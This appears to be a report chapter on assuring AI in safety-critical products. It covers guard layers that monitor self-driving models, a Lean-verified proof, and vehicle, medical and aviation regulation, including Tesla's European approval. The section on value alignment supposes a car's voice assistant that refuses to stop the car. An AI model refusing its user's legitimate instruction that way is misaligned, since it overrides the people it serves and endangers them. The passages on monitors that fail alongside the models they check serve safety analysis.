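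Waymo could collect that many in simulation, so a learned guard can still provide useful evidence. But the test would have to include the kinds of mistake the Driver makes on real roads, and the layer might fail in some of the same situations as the Driver. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a guard may need AI to perceive its surroundings, but they want AI-based checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Waymo hasn't published how many dangerous paths its layer catches or misses, so outsiders can't tell whether it meets that standard.

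### Why a machine-checked proof is different

In mathematics, an independent check can make an unassured model's output trustworthy. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Nobody had to trust Claude, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

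The hypothesis is an exact statement, so mathematicians can confirm that the Lean version expresses it correctly. Lean also checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Claude could have submitted a million wrong proofs without making Lean any more likely to accept one. With a guard that is wrong 5 percent of the time, repeated attempts make it more likely that an error gets through.

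Part of a guard for a self-driving car can be proven with the same certainty. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies Mobileye's distance rules in a mathematical model of the road. But no proof can establish that the measured distance to the car ahead is correct or that the pavement is dry. Also, no one has written an exact definition of safe driving that covers school buses, hand signals and burning vehicles.

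Some medical checks fall between the two. A program can compare a proposed dose exactly with the maximum for a patient's weight, but the recorded weight may be wrong, and a dose below the maximum may still be wrong for that patient.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI-generated plans and computer code. If the output passes an assured verification tool, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. The Riemann proof is good evidence of what a general-purpose model can do with a strong checker, but it doesn't suggest that a model this capable no longer needs one. The proof was trusted because it passed a checker built for mathematics, and driving has no equivalent checker.

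### Different sensors and layered defenses

Engineers can strengthen a guard by giving it its own sensors or perception software, so that it doesn't inherit the driving model's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of perception systems are generally more reliable than their individual members. But engineers can't assume that these systems fail independently, any more than they can with separately written programs, and some situations may cause errors in every system. In San Francisco, for example, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a driverless Cruise car. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data would have included such an event.

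A guard could also use a simpler representation of the road, such as a protective box around every object, without trying to identify the objects. In the Uber crash, the software repeatedly detected the victim but kept changing its classification. A guard that treated any object as an obstacle might have braked in time, but it might also brake for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby say current methods can't credibly show that the simpler representation is more reliable.

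Layers of protection can reduce that problem. Nuclear power plants usually have a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system as the last resort. In a car with similar layers, the main model might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A separate safety system with lower confidence in that classification could change lanes early. Without this middle layer, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car abruptly.

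The middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare, which is much easier to test than a guarantee of safety. If it reduced hard stops from one every 1,000 miles to one every 50,000, a company could confirm the improvement within a few hundred thousand miles. But the nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because all three of a plant's systems use conventional software, while a car's middle layer would depend on machine learning. If that layer failed to recognize a stopped school bus, nothing would trigger the emergency brake.

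### Very narrow operating conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a flat, dry, divided highway, and another an icy hill. Engineers would calculate a safe following distance for each. The car could keep a 40-meter gap on dry pavement and a much larger one when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, even before it detected ice.

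The proof for each micro-ODD can be rigorous, but the car must still identify which one it is in. If it classifies ice as dry pavement, it will apply the wrong proof. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the same idea to choose among several emergency systems, each designed for particular conditions. They think the selector's task may be simple enough to assure even if it uses machine learning. The evidence for both proposals is mainly calculations and engineering arguments, not road trials that compare crashes or false alarms.

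A company can also start with conditions in which mistakes are less harmful. Koopman and colleagues suggest limiting a new vehicle to about 12 miles per hour in most situations, because at that speed it can stop quickly and is less likely to kill a pedestrian it hits. Engineers could then allow higher speeds as they gathered evidence for each set of conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. If it ran on its own track instead of sharing the road, it wouldn't need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings, and engineers could assure its guard by conventional means. But it could no longer go wherever its passengers wanted, and it would have little use for a foundation model.

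## What regulators and standards require

The main safety rules for cars, medical products and aircraft apply to a finished product and its purpose, so a company can't satisfy them by showing that its base model is good in general. The rules differ in how much the company must prove before the product reaches the public. In the United States, for example, a carmaker can often sell a car before it has to answer to the federal regulator.

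### Engineering standards for cars

Carmakers follow several voluntary standards, which regulators and courts often treat as good practice. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. They then trace safety requirements down to individual components. Learned models fit this process poorly because nobody wrote their behavior as a list of requirements. The standard also doesn't address hazards that occur without a fault, such as a car driving into a closed lane while all its hardware and code work as designed.

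ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a language model accepts any sentence as input, the list of possible triggers has no obvious end. Feakins and colleagues also treat slow responses as a hazard under this standard, since a correct steering command is useless if it arrives too late.

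ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI. It calls for evidence covering an AI component's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. A carmaker can provide this evidence for a pedestrian detector trained on images it selected, but it can't link a requirement about pedestrians to billions of web pages that another company collected to train a model to predict text.

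Under the same standard, engineers should consider "value alignment", meaning that the system acts in line with human values and its users' intentions. Feakins and colleagues note that the standard has only a few short sections on this. One method it suggests is to specify the desired values, which in practice often means writing instructions in the model's prompt. Nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a safety-critical function. Another is to retrain the model with rewards for good behavior, but this is expensive and mostly controlled by the original developer, so a carmaker whose voice assistant refused to stop the car would have limited means of correcting the model itself.

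UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no passing score. A company could therefore use a general-purpose model if it had a convincing argument that the product is safe, but that argument might depend on facts about training that only the model's developer knows.

### The UN rules on driverless vehicles

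The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two regulations. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals, including the EU's members, Japan and Britain. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is also for countries with different systems, such as the United States and China. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, said the rules would take effect in late July 2026.

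The vote did not by itself change American law. A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must begin its own process for adopting it, but does not have to complete that process.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed global regulation. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning an organized way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the automated driving system can perform the entire driving task safely. It must also monitor its vehicles in service and report on their performance.

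Driverless vehicles must perform to the standard of a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard is stricter than the human average used in most crash comparisons, but the regulation doesn't define it numerically. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

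This leaves companies free to choose their technology. Wayve could submit an end-to-end system and Waymo a more structured one, and either could build on Gemini, but they could not submit Gemini's benchmark scores in place of evidence about the car. The flexibility also leaves much to the assessors, who have to judge whether a simulator is accurate or a list of hazards is complete. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

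### Selling first or asking first

American federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but include no test of how well software drives. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterward and can force a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Waymo, for example, has issued recalls over how its vehicles handled school buses and closed lanes.

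The government is now removing some equipment rules that assume a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. No federal standard requires the manufacturer to prove before sale that the software can brake at the right time.

States can be stricter. California requires permits for driverless cars, which let it bar Waymo from its freeways in November, one part of the company's operational design domain (ODD), without banning it from city streets. But in a state without such a permit system, a company could put a largely untested model in charge of a car that met the equipment standards. The company would risk lawsuits and a recall, but both usually come after something has gone wrong.

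Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and must specify the self-driving feature and the places and circumstances in which it may operate. The feature must be able to drive safely and legally under those conditions. The government's safety principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information.

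Britain plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but the permit it created in May 2026 allows driverless passenger services to begin earlier. A model's good record in Tokyo might help a company win authorization for London, but the company would have to show that the record was relevant to London's streets.

### Tesla's assisted driving system in Europe

Tesla's attempt to sell its supervised driving system across Europe has tested how much evidence a regulator will require for one use. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system, which Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on April 10, 2026, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. It is a Level 2 system for city streets and highways, so the driver remains responsible.

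Tesla's driver-assistance system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which governs such systems. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a country approve new technology that breaks an existing rule if the technology is at least as safe as the rule requires. Tesla's document *Article 39* lists the exemptions it wanted. One would let the car start maneuvers on ordinary roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it could monitor the driver visually. Another would let the car exceed the speed limit it had detected to match surrounding traffic.

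Each exemption needs its own justification. Evidence that the car recognizes pedestrians well doesn't show that drivers will react in time with their hands off the wheel. That depends on the drivers and on how well the car detects when they stop paying attention.

RDW did not accept the American record as a substitute for European evidence. When it granted the approval, it explained that the European and American versions of the software are "not comparable one-to-one". *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which RDW published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving with the system, and compared test cars that had it with recent Teslas that did not.

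By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so an absence of deaths would be very weak evidence of safety. They would also cause about 11 reported injuries, so an absence of injuries would be stronger evidence. However, RDW didn't define a relevant incident, and the record reflects both the system and the humans supervising it.

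RDW's conclusion also became more modest. When it granted the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the system strictly monitors the driver. In its later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only the second claim, which is much easier to support.

#### The dispute over speeding

Tesla's supervised self-driving system let European drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by a chosen margin. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration, in a letter of April 30, recommended that EU countries reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability. The agency argued that systematic speeding would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation.

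Denmark's road authority replied to concerns about speeding that the driver is responsible for obeying the limit. Estonia still had doubts about speeding but approved Tesla's FSD system for the same reason. The European Transport Safety Council, a nonprofit, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the speeding function was unlawful even if the driver is responsible.

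The countries disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and who should be responsible for it. The car exceeded the speed limit because Tesla had allowed it to, so a better model would not have settled the disagreement. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, described a related function more mildly, saying that the car adapts to other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.

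Tesla eventually conceded much of this. In November, RDW approved cutting the maximum margin from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 80 kilometers per hour, the highest setting fell from 120 to 88. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at the old maximum needed 125 percent more distance to brake than a car at the limit, and one at the new maximum needs 21 percent more.

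Jakobi adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and that the driver must hold the wheel above 130 kilometers per hour. Tesla also made the system warn inattentive drivers sooner and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. These changes reduced the risk through the product's settings and driver monitoring, and no one had to show that the underlying model had improved.

#### The unpublished safety file

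Outsiders can't check most of RDW's reasoning, because it has kept the safety file secret. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW told them that publishing the details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. European experts in vehicle safety law thought RDW was withholding far too much.

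RDW says its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and that it did not rely on the company's word alone. It has also required Tesla to submit monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. These are real safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how large a safety difference RDW found or how uncertain that finding was.

The evidence that Tesla did publish is weak. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Any difference could come from the drivers as easily as from the software. The engineers had driven only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles with the system, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted hard braking, horn use and turn signals instead. Researchers told Reuters that some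 of these measures were poor indicators of crash risk.

The EU may vote on December 15. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. According to Jakobi, twelve had accepted the Dutch approval by early December, most recently Italy. Karlsson (2026), in *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU*, reported in November that Finland had approved it too. France, which had objected to the speeding and the driver monitoring, now plans to vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

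If the EU votes to authorize Tesla's exemption, the European Commission must then propose changes to the ordinary rules for driver assistance, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains. Evidence about Tesla's system, much of it secret, could therefore lead to looser rules for every carmaker. ETSC complains that the committee meets in private and gives outside groups no formal chance to comment.

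### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates base models themselves, separately from their uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy, and explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group.

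A model can meet all these requirements and still be unfit for a particular high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system has further duties that depend on the system's intended purpose. The provider must manage the risks of that purpose, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The training and test data must also suit the places where customers will use the system and the people there. Web data collected for no particular purpose rarely comes with evidence that it does.

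Companies can take on these duties without training a model. If a hospital turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to one the Act lists as high-risk. A company that builds a triage product on GPT or Claude and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start.

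In the hospital's case, the chatbot's original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then be fully responsible, with little access to the model it had to justify. Carmakers have the same problem with closed models, and the Act only partly solves it.

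The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage |
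| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in many products that already have EU safety rules |

Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, even though failures in their AI can kill people. They remain under their own safety laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act therefore requires Google to give some documentation to a carmaker that uses Gemini, but the carmaker proves the car's safety under vehicle law. In December 2025, the Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices.

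### Medical products and their intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency judges intent from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and from the product's design. A general chatbot isn't usually a device just because people ask it about their symptoms. If a company sells the same model for detecting skin cancer, it must show the FDA that the product is safe and effective for that purpose.

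The FDA applies the same principle to specialized foundation models. For example, it cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that flags possible rib fractures on CT scans and is built on the company's own foundation model. The clearance covers only that task, not whatever else the model might learn to find.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software for doctors from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, the software must support a recommendation about a patient, must not analyze medical images or signals, and must let the doctor review the basis for the recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A language model that drafts dosage advice for a doctor could qualify, but the same model would not qualify if it gave that advice directly to a patient, because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals.

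The condition that doctors can review the basis for a tool's advice is hard to apply to language models. A model can cite a guideline and give a sensible explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A busy doctor may also accept the advice without reading the guideline. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance so that it would not enforce the device rules for some tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. More products built on language models can now reach doctors without FDA review, so hospitals have to do more of the checking.

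The FDA has no separate approval for the base models used in products that remain devices. Its advisers met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in general, and again in November 2025 to discuss mental health products. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. A chatbot for depression poses hazards that a medical exam doesn't measure, such as failing, halfway through a long conversation, to recognize that someone is suicidal.

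The FDA partly addresses the problem of changing models by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This works well only if the manufacturer decides when to update the model, because it can't run the promised tests on a change that a supplier makes without notice.

### Machine learning in aircraft

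The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It builds on earlier guidance that divides AI systems into three groups: systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with people, and systems that act more independently. The proposal covers the first two groups and does not yet impose binding requirements for machine learning in aircraft.

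EASA's main idea is "learning assurance". In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace requirements to the code. For a learned component, EASA wants engineers to define its operating conditions, show that the training data cover those conditions completely and in the right proportions, and verify that the trained model performs well throughout them. For a system that finds runways with a camera, the conditions might include the runway's length, the angle of approach, the time of day and the visibility.

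A small vision model trained to recognize runways can fit this process. A model trained on the web has no defined conditions that its data should cover, so the engineer can't show that the coverage is complete. EASA has so far concentrated on more conventional machine learning and left most questions about general-purpose models for later. An airline could still use a general-purpose model to summarize maintenance notes, provided an assured process caught any error before it affected an aircraft.

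### Too slow and too lenient

Companies complain that this kind of approval takes too long. RDW examined Tesla's system for more than 18 months, and the UN's global regulation took roughly ten years to finalize, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Long reviews are a bigger problem for products built on general-purpose models, because providers may retire a model 12 to 18 months after release. A model that was new at the start of an 18-month review could be unavailable by the end.

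Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, went further and wrote that France's delay "will result in deaths", The News International reports. This would be true if drivers supervising Tesla's system had fewer fatal crashes than they would without it. The fair comparison is with a modern car that already has automatic emergency braking, and ETSC says independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assistance adds any safety benefit beyond such features. RDW's comparison with recent Teslas could help answer the question, but its results are in the secret file.

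Safety groups complain that regulators require too little. ETSC asks why European countries should adopt the system while American authorities are investigating the US version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers in some circumstances. RDW can fairly reply that the European software is different, but both versions come from the same company, so a fault in one is a good reason to test for it in the other.

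Money and time can also affect how thorough a review is. The News International reports that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill from the authority RDW for five months of work, and that RDW proposed a less detailed review. RDW says it assesses every manufacturer "objectively and independently".

Europe is also poorly equipped to learn from crashes that happen after a system is approved. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, the US accident investigator. American investigators have examined crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, which several European countries also allow on their motorways. A Dutch driver in a similar crash would have to rely on the manufacturer's reports and on the authority that approved the system.
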